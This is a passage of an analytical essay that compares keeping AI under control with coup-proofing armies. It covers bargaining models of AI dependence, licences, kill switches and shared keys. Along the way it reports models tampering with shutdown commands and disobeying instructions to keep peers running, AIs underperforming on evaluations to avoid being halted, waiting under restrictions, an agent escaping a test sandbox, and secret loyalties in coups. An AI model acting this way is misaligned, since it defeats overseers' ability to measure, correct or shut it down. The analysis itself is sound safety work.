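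Mohseni cites experiments in which AI systems acted as if they had goals their developers had not intended. In 2025 researchers found that some models would tamper with a shutdown command to finish their tasks, and in the peer-preservation experiments of 2026 all eight models sometimes disobeyed instructions so that another AI would keep running. But researchers usually design such tests to bring this behaviour out, so the results are a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use.

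These tests also don't show a lasting drive to gather resources. A model trained to finish tasks might disable a shutdown command because, like a bug, it is in the way. Removing obstacles could still be enough for the first step. A system that does this has a reason to look for unlicensed chips if its chip licence is about to lapse in the middle of a job, even if it doesn't care about its own survival.

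### Whether capability brings independence

Greater capability helps an AI replace some of the things people provide much more than others. An AI that writes better software needs less computing for the same work, and one that negotiates better can rent servers from more firms. But even an AI that plans superbly may still be unable to forge a regulator's signature, and it cannot make chips without a factory.

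Greater capability can even increase dependence, because the most capable AI systems tend to use the most chips and electricity. A company that could run its old AI on any rented server might have only two suppliers that can run the new one.

Biology has examples of dependence lasting and of it ending. Mitochondria, which release energy from food inside cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Nearly all complex cells still need them after more than a billion years. However, Mohseni cites a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do what it had needed them for.

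People's leverage can also shrink and still be enough. In the earlier bargaining example, exchange failed once independence reached 0.75, because people needed a quarter of the resources. If independence rises to 0.85, the AI gives up less than 0.15 of the resources. But if AI has meanwhile made resources ten times as productive as they were before AI, rather than four times, people need only 0.1, and exchange can still benefit both sides. Exchange fails when independence reaches 1, however productive resources become, because the AI then gives up nothing.

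The second step therefore seems sound for natural dependence in the long run, though Cotra and Lee differ by decades on how long that will take. For engineered dependence, the step is true of some inputs and doubtful for others.

### Promises that a stronger AI would not keep

People who expect to lose their leverage over AI might try to agree on terms while they still have it. They would then face the same commitment problem as a presidential guard when coup plotters promise to preserve its privileges, because the other side could break its promise once it had the upper hand.

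*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995), the standard account, starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful. Suppose two sides each have a 50% chance of winning everything, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it. Each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave each more than that. Fearon argues that such a settlement nearly always exists. Rational sides may still fail to reach it because each has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff, or because they cannot trust each other to keep to it.

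The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this account to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He sets aside far stronger systems because the stronger side in a very unequal fight loses almost nothing. With systems near human level, he expects both kinds of failure to be unusually likely, because people find AI's abilities hard to measure and those abilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps.

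The size of the jump in capability matters. Suppose people and AI divide one unit of resources this year and another next year. If they fought this year, people would have a 90% chance of winning, and the winner would take both years' resources, less the fifth destroyed in the fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.6, or 1.44 units, to people. If they keep the peace, people can get at most everything this year plus whatever the AI could not profitably fight for next year.

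| People's chance of winning next year | The most they can get next year | The most they can get from two years of peace | Better than fighting now (1.44)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.76 | 1.76 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.60 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.44 | 1.44 | Equal |
| 10% | 0.28 | 1.28 | No |

In the last row, people do better by attacking this year, even if the AI offers them everything it has now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 0.8 each year to war. But next year the AI could expect 0.72 from fighting, so it would not settle for the 0.2 this deal would leave it. A war that a declining side starts for this reason is called preventive. Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 had a similar motive. Goldstein adds that the rising side may see the attack coming and strike first. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem, including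 preventive war, to the same mechanism.

Some agreements would shift power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and people become weaker if they let it improve itself. Goldstein compares this with the Golan Heights, which gave whoever held them such an advantage that Israel and its neighbour could not bargain over them. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because limited improvement still means a limited shift in power. Judging by the table, though, two sides can bargain over a limited shift, and Goldstein himself recommends capping how fast AI improves.

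A slow shift of power from people to AI avoids a war but doesn't protect people's position. They could make a small concession each year, never find one worth fighting over, and end up with as little as if they had lost their power all at once.

### When people would halt

In Mohseni's model of the commitment problem, people can halt the move to more capable, independent AI after a first period and keep the present arrangement, which is a milder option than war. If they let the move continue, they bargain with the AI again when it is in a stronger position.

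Mohseni's example starts with an AI that has an independence of 0.2 and low bargaining power. If the AI is wholly unaligned, the example's parameters imply that people get about 62% of the resources and a payoff of 0.84, while the AI produces 0.76 units of output. In the second period the AI is fifty times as capable, and resources are so much more productive that people would need only about 19% of them to stay as well off. With the rest, the AI would produce about 81 units, more than a hundred times what it gets if people halt.

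But if its independence has risen to 0.9, it could produce 90 units alone, so it would leave people less than a tenth of the resources and a payoff below 0.63. People foresee this and halt, so both sides lose the gains that a trustworthy promise would have secured.

Mohseni, who calls such a halt inefficient, tested how often it happens across a grid of values for the AI's later independence and bargaining power. With an unaligned AI, people halted inefficiently in 65% of cases. The share rose to 86% at an alignment of 0.8, then fell to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 and above. Moderate alignment makes these halts more common because it improves the present arrangement, which gives people more to lose, but is too weak to protect them later. The percentages come from one set of numbers and are not forecasts.

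A device that reliably bound the AI to future terms would prevent these halts. People would have to negotiate those terms early, because an AI that no longer needed people could insist on terms that were worse for them. They would also have to trust the device to restrain an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it. In the delivery company's case, the managers could require outside inspections and a licence for every future version before they gave the AI control of the accounts. If they waited until the AI ran the whole business, its refusal to accept the same terms could stop every lorry.

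### Why a capable AI might look weak

People can halt at the right time only if they know how capable the AI has become. In another of Mohseni's models, they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they cannot tell whether it is aligned, and a misaligned one would do more harm than an aligned one would do good. A capable AI can hide its ability at some loss to itself, but an evaluation sometimes reveals it.

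Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI and the evaluation catches half of the AIs that hide their ability. An AI that shows its ability gets nothing, while one that hides it can expect 5, minus whatever it loses by hiding. If that loss is less than 5, every highly capable AI hides, whether or not it is aligned, so catching one tells people nothing about its alignment. Evaluations then fail to reveal capability exactly when people need to know it. This result requires highly capable AIs to be fairly rare, since otherwise people would stop trusting a weak score.

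Mohseni notes that researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. This shows that they can do it, but not that they choose to do it to avoid being halted. An AI that did not mind being halted would have no motive to hide its capability. The aligned AI in the model is also aligned only in a narrow sense. It cares whether people benefit from its continuing, but not about honesty or about giving cover to misaligned systems that hide in the same way.

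Mohseni advises against deciding to halt an AI based on its capability alone. Engineered dependence offers an alternative. Suppose the company lets a capable AI continue under strict licences, which is worth 6 to the AI, and halts only AIs it catches hiding their capability. Hiding is still worth at most 5, so a capable AI does better by showing what it can do. This works only if the licences make a capable AI safe enough to run.

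### Purges and first strikes

Rulers who want to weaken their armies have long risked being overthrown before they can do so. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours it had arrested Sharif and taken over the main state buildings.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, explains when rulers dare to purge officers. Suppose officers have a 20% chance of succeeding in a coup today but expect that chance to recover to 50% next year. The ruler can purge enough of them to cut next year's chance to 20%, because the officers would still gain nothing by striking now. A harsher purge would make them revolt at once. If their chance is already higher today than it will be next year, they have no reason to wait, and any purge gives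 them more reason to strike now.

We would therefore expect rulers to purge when the army is temporarily weak, although they need protection most when it is strong. Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 dictatorships between 1969 and 2003. Leaders were more likely to purge, and removed more senior officers, when the estimated risk of a successful coup was below its usual level for the country. Those who had taken power in a coup purged most in their first years, just after showing how much armed support they had. A later article, *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* (Sudduth 2017), finds the same pattern for coup-proofing in general, which becomes less likely as the risk of a coup rises.

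Researchers disagree about whether purges make rulers safer. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, studied 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004 and found that coups were more likely where purges were more common. They think insiders who fear being purged next strike first. But Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, reports that military purges in the previous three years reduce the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13%.

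The disagreement may come partly from what the studies count. Bove and Rivera's data cover jailings and executions, including those of opponents outside the regime, while Sudduth's 2016 data also include officers whom the ruler only dismissed or demoted. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* suggests that executions may frighten the survivors more than demotions do. Most purges do not end in a successful coup. *Purging Militaries* lists 1,007 purges in 116 dictatorships between 1965 and 2005, while Bove and Rivera count only 134 coups over a longer period. But rulers may time their purges carefully, so these counts do not show that a purge at a bad moment is safe.

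Sudduth's model implies that an AI that expects to become much stronger has a reason to put up with restrictions today, just as officers wait for their chances of a successful coup to recover. If the AI has a 1% chance of escaping control now and would have a 20% chance next year without new restrictions, people can cut next year's chance almost to 1% without giving it a reason to act at once. That favours imposing restrictions early. It also means that years of good behaviour under restrictions may show only that the AI is waiting.

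However, a particular version of an AI may gain nothing by waiting. If the company's next system will be a new model with different goals, the present version will not benefit from the new model's greater capability. Its position is then closer to that of Wagner's commanders before their contract deadline than to that of an officer whose prospects are improving. Halting further development while keeping the present version in service threatens it less than replacing it would.

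Mistakes could also provoke a first strike. Sudduth notes in her review of coup-proofing that soldiers know little about the government's plans, so they may wrongly believe it is about to break its promises. Similarly, if the company cut its AI's computing power to save money, the AI might think the managers were about to shut it down.

### Competitors who drop the restrictions

People may also give up their leverage over AI voluntarily. As AI gets faster, waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of its time, so a company that drops approvals gains a bigger advantage each year over one that keeps them.

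Suppose two delivery companies each earn £10 million a year while both restrict their AI. If one drops the restrictions, it wins customers and earns £13 million, while the other earns £6 million. If both drop them, neither gains customers, and accidents reduce each company's earnings to £8 million. Each company earns more by dropping the restrictions, whatever the other does, but if both drop them, both earn less than if they had kept them. A fine of more than £3 million would make keeping the restrictions more profitable, provided the regulator could detect when a company dropped them. Accidents would have the same effect if they cost the responsible company enough, but much of the harm from a powerful AI could fall on other people.

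Armies provide only indirect evidence about such pressure. Rulers often relax their restrictions on the army when a foreign threat becomes grave, as Saddam Hussein did in 1986. Sudduth reports that China's leaders promoted more officers with combat experience after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But she also finds that rulers who fear both a coup and a foreign enemy often put their own survival first, and some go on purging. A ruler may die in a coup, so he has a stronger reason to keep the restrictions than a developer who expects others to bear most of the harm. Commercial competition may also continue indefinitely, whereas a ruler can restore his restrictions once a war ends.

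Competition can also select among AI systems. In one of Mohseni's simulations, AI gradually becomes more capable and independent, and four-fifths of the AI population starts out with an alignment of 0.99 or higher. If the mix of systems never changes, people's average welfare falls below its pre-AI level about three-quarters of the way through this change. If the systems that produce most for their own goals spread quickly, it does so less than a third of the way through. Developers can cause this without wanting misaligned AI if they keep copying whichever systems produce most.

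Rules that apply to every company remove the advantage of dropping restrictions, but only within the countries that enforce them. Countries can still compete with each other, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a state might attack a rival about to develop superintelligence, because the rival could not credibly promise to use its new power with restraint. A government that drops restrictions to develop superintelligence first weakens its control over its own AI and gives other states a reason to act before it succeeds.

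### The case that leverage lasts long enough

Defenders of dependence can reply, as AI Impacts argues, that an AI cannot become independent in secret because people would notice it practising the work of its own supply chain. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that people could see and attack an ordinary robot economy before it was complete. The post describes a scenario in which an AI that controls a country hides its factories underground, but says this would be difficult because the factories would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy.

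This is a strong argument against a sudden, secret break with people, but a weaker one against a gradual, open break. If companies automate chip factories and power stations because doing so is profitable, AI gets all the practice it needs while everyone watches. People would have to recognise that an ordinary commercial success had also reduced their leverage. They might not, as in an AI Impacts example where people ask an AI to show that it can rebuild itself from scratch. Tracking how much of AI's labour, chips and power still depends on people, as Mohseni advises, would make the loss easier to see.

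Another advantage of engineered dependence is that people can change its terms. If a system does better than expected on a hacking test, a regulator can halve its next computing allowance, shorten its licence from thirty days to seven or require a second signature. Each change also makes the AI less useful and may alarm it, and none of them helps if it already has unlicensed chips. But as long as the permits work, people can add restrictions as the need arises and don't have to foresee them all at the start.

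Dependence may not need to last for ever, either. Mohseni argues that it will fail in the end, but still values it because it could give people time to learn to verify alignment, enforce commitments and give AI goals that it can fully satisfy. Five years of dependence would be useful if they let researchers find a reliable test of alignment before AI became independent enough for exchange to fail. They would be much less useful if companies used them to automate the work that kept AI dependent, and could even do harm if smooth cooperation persuaded people that they no longer needed such a test.

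## Whether people would cut off the supply, and who holds it

A regulator who can halve an AI's computing allowance has leverage only if the AI, or the company that runs it, expects the regulator to use that power. Such threats become harder to believe as people rely more on an AI, because cutting it off would also hurt them. A delivery company that cut off its AI, for example, would stop its own lorries.

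Some recent papers treat this reliance as a danger in itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a sudden breakout with a gradual loss of power as society comes to depend on AI. It quotes a European code of practice that defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It is unclear whether this definition covers managers who have a working off switch but depend on the model too much to use it.

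*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. It adds that handing decisions to AI does not by itself take away people's control. People may still have the right to decide, institutions that can change the arrangement, and something to replace the AI with. Whether they have a replacement largely determines how much they would lose by switching the AI off.

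### A hospital with and without a fallback

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to schedule operations, assign beds and check prescriptions, and the managers begin to suspect that it is falsifying records. They can suspend it for a day while they investigate. If the staff have practised working without it, the hospital has to postpone 40 operations. If they have not, it has to postpone 300. If the suspicion is right, leaving the AI running would do as much harm as postponing 1,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

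The managers should suspend the AI if the chance that they are right, multiplied by 1,000, exceeds the number of operations they would postpone.

| Fallback | Operations postponed, on average | Suspicion needed to justify a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 40 | 4% |
| Written down but never tested, and works half the time | 170 | 17% |
| None | 300 | 30% |

In a hospital without a tested fallback, an AI could avoid suspension by keeping the managers' suspicion at about 10%, so the threat of suspension would do little to deter it. But testing a fallback with four drills a year, each postponing ten operations, would disrupt care as much as one real suspension. Hospitals that never expect to switch off the AI will be tempted to skip the drills, and their staff's skills will fade.

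A hospital can postpone some operations until the next day, but a power grid's fallback has to take over at once because supply and demand must match from second to second.

The fallback could be another company's AI. The hospital could then suspend the first system with little disruption, but a second AI would not help if it had the same fault or if the managers had come to distrust AI in general.

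An expiring licence does not solve the problem, because letting it lapse would postpone the same operations. If a regulator renews the licence after a clear breach because the hospital cannot cope without the system, the regulator's next threat also becomes less believable.

Hospitals may also wait for one another to act. Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI. Each hospital that suspends it for misbehaviour gives the developer more reason to fix the fault, and this added pressure is worth 10 operations to every hospital. A hospital that acts alone loses 40 operations and gains 10. If all ten act, each loses 40 and gains 100. Lo and Zhao reach a similar result for people who take the trouble to support only helpful AI. Even if they get some private benefit from this, the practice survives only if enough others already follow it.

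### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. An AI agent in a closed test environment had found a gap in the network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training Again* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed.

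OpenAI has since described a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the output also stops if the system itself fails. This makes the system a form of engineered dependence as well as an off switch, because the models can work only while it does.

The 35 seconds are a small part of the reaction time. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* described rules that require staff to pause the affected work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. With the September timings, 48 minutes could pass before anyone gave the order.

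OpenAI has said little about what the pause cost. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, reports that the company described the decision as carrying a competitive cost, but gives no figure. Two related costs are easier to see:

- OpenAI will not restart the affected training run and will begin a new one with more safeguards.
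- The monitoring that it relies on adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors.

Competitors need not pause at the same time. In an earlier pause, OpenAI halted some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out. Axios noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

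These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop its own models even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to do so again. But the September pause covered only internal research, and ChatGPT and the service that OpenAI sells to other companies kept running. The pause is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone would switch off a widely used system, or whether the threat of being switched off would make an AI behave better.

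### Cutting off models that people were using

A better test came in June 2026, when the American government caused the withdrawal of two models that businesses were already using. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Commerce Department letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department reportedly acted because someone had found a way round the safeguards that kept the models from helping with cyberattacks.

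Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Some businesses had to stop in the middle of their work, usually with no contractual remedy. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

So a government will cut off an AI in wide use, at least for a few weeks. But the order covered only two models from one company, and many users could switch to other models. The department also lost little by it. The losses fell on Anthropic and its customers, many of them abroad. People find it easier to withhold something when others bear the loss, which makes their threats more believable but gives them less reason to be careful.

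Users who have lost a supply once look for another. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still cut it off in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it was allied with the United States. Russia revived an old system and China built a new one. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

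Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access to AI, run models on their own computers, and keep open-weight models in reserve, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. These measures would make it easier for a hospital to suspend a foreign company's AI. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so keeping such models in reserve could weaken control over AI in general. People would then have to rely on controlling the chips that AI runs on.

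### When suppliers compete

People gain little leverage from holding something an AI needs if the AI can get it from someone else. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can each supply a needed input, each group gets only its disagreement point, the payoff it would receive without a deal, however much the AI depends on the input.

Suppose a data centre earns £10 million a month with electricity and nothing without it. If only one power company can supply it, at a cost of £1 million a month, that company could charge almost £10 million. If three companies can each supply the whole data centre at that cost, they undercut one another until the price falls to about £1 million. The data centre still needs electricity, but its suppliers have lost their bargaining power. One company also couldn't stop a misbehaving AI by refusing to supply it, because another would take the contract.

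The three companies could recover their leverage by agreeing to charge £7 million and share the profit of £6 million. Each would then earn £2 million, but a company that secretly offered electricity for £6 million could win the contract and earn £5 million. A joint refusal has the same weakness, so the companies need a way to detect and punish whoever breaks it.

The result applies to workers too. Tens of millions of workers would be hard to bribe or coerce, but if they are interchangeable, they have little bargaining power unless they act together. The result depends on Mohseni's assumption that the suppliers are identical. If the data centre needed the full output of all three power companies, any one of them could shut it down.

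A union, a cartel or a licensing authority can turn many weak suppliers into one strong one. Mohseni calls this a chokepoint, and whoever runs it can use the leverage for their own benefit. In an example that Mohseni computed, a small group that controls what the AI needs stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI does not care about people at all. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must be highly aligned from a much earlier stage. The example assumes that these people also have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. Mohseni therefore recommends asking who benefits from control of computing, as well as whether it makes AI safer.

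### Power over other people

The same chokepoint gives its holder power over everyone who uses the AI. An authority that could stop the AI in every hospital could demand favours from the hospitals, or threaten a region over how it voted. Mohseni notes that states that depend little on taxes from their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. A government that relied on AI for most of its work might need its citizens even less.

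Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and both could refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, units that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building held back, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler no longer needs their consent.

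AI also makes plots easier to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs the help of 500 officers and officials, and each has a 1% chance of warning the government. The chance that none of them does is less than 1%. If AI can replace all but five of them, the chance rises to 95%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could openly replace people with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others use, such as a military AI that appears to obey the government until the person it is secretly loyal to gives an order. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a takeover.

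Engineered dependence most directly affects the first and third. If the AI cares only about its next licence, it has the same reason to help whoever controls the licence with a coup as with deliveries. In that case, the dependence that stops the AI from rebelling also removes the chance that it will refuse. An AI that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the check that soldiers once provided, but it would refuse because of its values, not because it needs a licence.

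Today's armed forces still need people to repair vehicles, load weapons and hold streets, so a coup by AI alone remains a future concern. Some checks could weaken sooner, because AI can take over office work before it can do everything soldiers do. The holder of the key would also need technicians to run the licensing system. Those technicians could refuse to cooperate, but there would be far fewer of them than soldiers in an army.

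### The Pentagon and its supplier

Powerful customers do not like a supplier to have power over them. Anthropic asked the American defence department for assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

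The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

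The government's worry has some force. An army that relies on an AI in battle has reason to fear a supplier who could change it or switch it off, even one that has behaved well so far, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the country fights. But a supplier who can refuse is also one of the few outside checks on how a government uses military AI. If the department accepts only models that no outsider can influence, it alone will control them, which is the situation Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

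Mohseni's result about competing suppliers suggests that one company's conditions will not restrain such a customer for long. The department can buy from a competitor that asks for fewer assurances, so the conditions hold only if every capable supplier insists on them or the law requires them.

### Sharing the keys

One remedy is to divide the key among several holders, perhaps a developer, a court, a regulator and a foreign government. As with the chip regulators' signatures, requiring more approvals prevents more misuse but delays more honest users. The number of approvals required also affects whether the holders would stop a dangerous system.

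Suppose there are five holders. Each has a 10% chance of siding with plotters and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a sound renewal. If the AI is dangerous, each has only a 60% chance of refusing to renew, because cutting it off would do so much harm. The table assumes they decide independently.

| Approvals needed to keep the AI running | Plotters get enough approvals | Holders wrongly block a sound renewal | Holders stop a dangerous AI |
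|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% | 8% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 68% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% | 91% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 99% |

Requiring only one approval gives almost no protection, for the same reason that competing power companies have no leverage. Requiring all five makes misuse very hard but gives every holder a veto, which they could use to demand favours. Even if no holder did that, two in five sound renewals would fail. With these numbers, requiring three or four approvals looks like a better compromise.

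The independence of the holders matters as much as their number. If a president can replace three of the five with loyalists, plotters need only the president's support to get the three required approvals. The chance of misuse is then at least the chance that the president joins the plot, perhaps 10%, instead of 0.9%. Holders in different branches of government or different countries are harder to replace, but they disagree more and take longer to consult.

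If the holders cannot agree, an AI system that needs its licence renewed stops working, while one that has only an off switch keeps running. Any holder who prefers that result therefore has a reason to prolong the argument. For example, a government that wanted to disable another country's hospitals could keep asking for more evidence until the licences for their AI ran out.

The rules for stopping and restarting can differ. Any one holder could be allowed to stop the AI for a day, while keeping it off for longer would require three holders. This allows a quick response without letting one person shut it down indefinitely. If each of the five holders wrongly stopped the AI for a day once every two years, it would be off for two and a half days a year. The hospital would then postpone about 100 operations a year with a tested fallback, and about 750 without one.

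## Loyalty without dependence, and how far the comparison holds

However people share control of an AI, they are guarding against one that would misbehave if it could. Some governments take few such precautions with their armies. The United States has some of the strongest armed forces in the world and does little coup-proofing, yet it has never had a military coup. If people could make an AI loyal in the same way, they would have much less need to ration its computing.

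Political scientists have two main explanations for such armies. Samuel Huntington credits the officers' own norms, while Peter Feaver stresses the government's ability to catch and punish disobedience.

### What officers learn to value

Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) treats officers as professionals, much like doctors, because they have a special skill, set their own entry standards and feel responsible for society's safety. Huntington recommended an arrangement he called objective control. As Blankshain describes it in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (2020), the government leaves operations and tactics largely to the officers, who leave politics and policy to the government. Huntington thought this autonomy made officers more professional and therefore more obedient. If so, obedience need not reduce fighting power, since Talmadge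 found that effective armies also let field commanders decide.

ACOUP's *Collections*, an essay from a history blog, objects that this argument is circular. Huntington counts accepting civilian authority as part of professionalism, so a professional army obeys by definition. Germany's officers were famous for their professionalism, but by 1918 General Erich Ludendorff was effectively running the country. In ACOUP's view, American norms are one part of a bargain in which soldiers stay out of domestic politics, politicians don't use them politically, and the public holds them in high esteem.

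The bargain nearly failed at the start. By March 1783 Congress had done nothing about the pensions it had promised the officers of the Continental Army. Anonymous letters in their camp at Newburgh, New York, threatened that the army would refuse to disband, and a faction in Congress encouraged the officers because it wanted a stronger central government. George Washington arrived unexpectedly at the officers' meeting and appealed to their honour. Then, as he put on his new spectacles, he remarked that he had gone grey and almost blind in his country's service, and the conspiracy collapsed almost at once.

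Newburgh shows that norms can restrain armed men with a real grievance, but the outcome there depended heavily on Washington. Congress later added structural limits. It repeatedly refused to create a powerful general staff on the German model, and the law still bars the country's highest-ranking officer from commanding troops.

Many officers learn their profession's norms at military academies, so comparing countries with and without one allows a broader test. Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster made this comparison for 1950 to 2004 in *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*. In a typical year about 5% of countries had a coup attempt, and having an academy raised the estimated risk by about 1.8 percentage points. The effect was not statistically significant in democracies, but coup attempts there were so rare that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

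Böhmelt and colleagues suggest two reasons why military academies might make coups more likely. One is that academies can teach officers to serve the nation rather than the government of the day, which gives them grounds for removing a government they think is harming it. Turkish officers, for example, justified three coups as a defence of Atatürk's principles, which their academy taught. The other is that classmates come to trust one another, so plotters have people they can safely approach. The core of Egypt's Free Officers, who overthrew the king, came from a single academy class. The data cannot show which reason matters more. Countries with strong armies are also more likely to have academies, so the academies themselves may not be the cause.

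Foreign training has a similar record. Fair Observer reports that American training of foreign officers between 1970 and 2009 was associated with a doubling of the yearly risk of a coup, from 1% to 2%. The training may not have caused the whole increase, because the United States may have chosen to train armies in unstable countries.

### Catching and punishing disobedience

Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, treats the government as an employer and the army as its agent. Both want a safe country, but they may disagree about how to protect it, and officers know more about military matters. An officer "works" by doing what the government wants and "shirks" by doing something else. Shirking is usually much milder than a coup. An officer can leak a plan, exaggerate its dangers or carry it out slowly.

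Suppose a general thinks an order is foolish. He values delaying it at 10 and would count dismissal as a loss of 40. If the government notices half of all delays and dismisses 40% of the generals it catches, he can expect to lose 8 by delaying, so he delays. If it dismisses 60% of them, he can expect to lose 12, so he obeys. Norms can also change his decision. If he would feel ashamed of disobeying, and counts that shame as a loss of 3, he obeys even at the 40% dismissal rate.

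Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* quotes Feaver's finding that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians did not practise objective control during the Cold War. Objective control therefore cannot explain the country's success in that period, though Huntington thought it would. Punishment for insubordination was also uncertain. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines two clear cases. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but Colin Powell, the country's most senior officer, kept his post after blocking President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

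Punishment also requires other people to obey. Truman's dismissal of MacArthur worked, even though MacArthur commanded an army, because MacArthur's subordinates accepted it. In 1999, Pakistan's army refused to accept the dismissal of its chief. Feaver's explanation therefore seems to need some of Huntington's norms, at least among the officers who have to carry out the punishment.

Close monitoring can make an army's advice worse. Blankshain summarises the work of Risa Brooks, who studied American planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The civilians at the Pentagon used strict oversight to make officers comply with policies the officers disliked. This settled who was in charge, but it cut discussion short and narrowed the range of views that planners heard.

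Obedience also doesn't guarantee that the government will use the army well. Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, finds that American officers' resistance to civilian leaders since 2001 has stayed within constitutional norms. She also describes how President Trump dismissed many senior officers in 2025 and replaced several with people he considered more loyal to his agenda. Huntington called tying an army to one faction "subjective control" and wanted to avoid it.

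### Paying for loyalty

A ruler can also try to make soldiers content by paying and equipping them well. Gabriel Leon studied 153 countries from 1963 to 1999 and found that coups were more likely where military spending was a small share of the economy (as described by Econlib, 2016). Böhmelt and colleagues likewise found fewer coup attempts where governments spent more per soldier.

But weapons and money that please an army also strengthen it. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* found that giving armies more resources deterred coup attempts. Sudduth notes that this research and an earlier study also link better-funded armies to a higher chance of a successful coup. Such an army may stay content for years and then become very dangerous if the government tries to cut its budget.

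The earlier example of the general shows how this happens. He had a strength of 4 and a status quo benefit of 0.3, and was barely willing to stay loyal because a coup had an 80% chance of success. If higher pay raises the benefit to 0.4 and he spends it all on houses, he stays loyal unless the chance of success exceeds 90%. If the money also raises his strength to 6, he stays loyal only if the chance is 80% or less. It is now 86%, so the higher pay leads him to attempt a coup.

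Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, explains why a dictator may have to keep conceding more to the army. When only the army can protect a dictator from a mass uprising, it can demand more independence and a say in policy, and threaten to intervene if the dictator breaks the resulting agreement. Svolik found that armies intervened most often where the threat of an uprising was moderate.

Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* reports that dictators could protect themselves either by paying the army very well or by keeping it weak. Dictators who did either had about a 0.5% chance of falling to a coup each year, compared with 2% for those in between. But new democracies that inherited the best-funded armies had a 40% chance of falling to a coup within ten years, compared with less than 10% for those that inherited the weakest. However, weak armies were more likely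 to go along with an elected leader who seized extra powers, as Tunisia's did in 2021.

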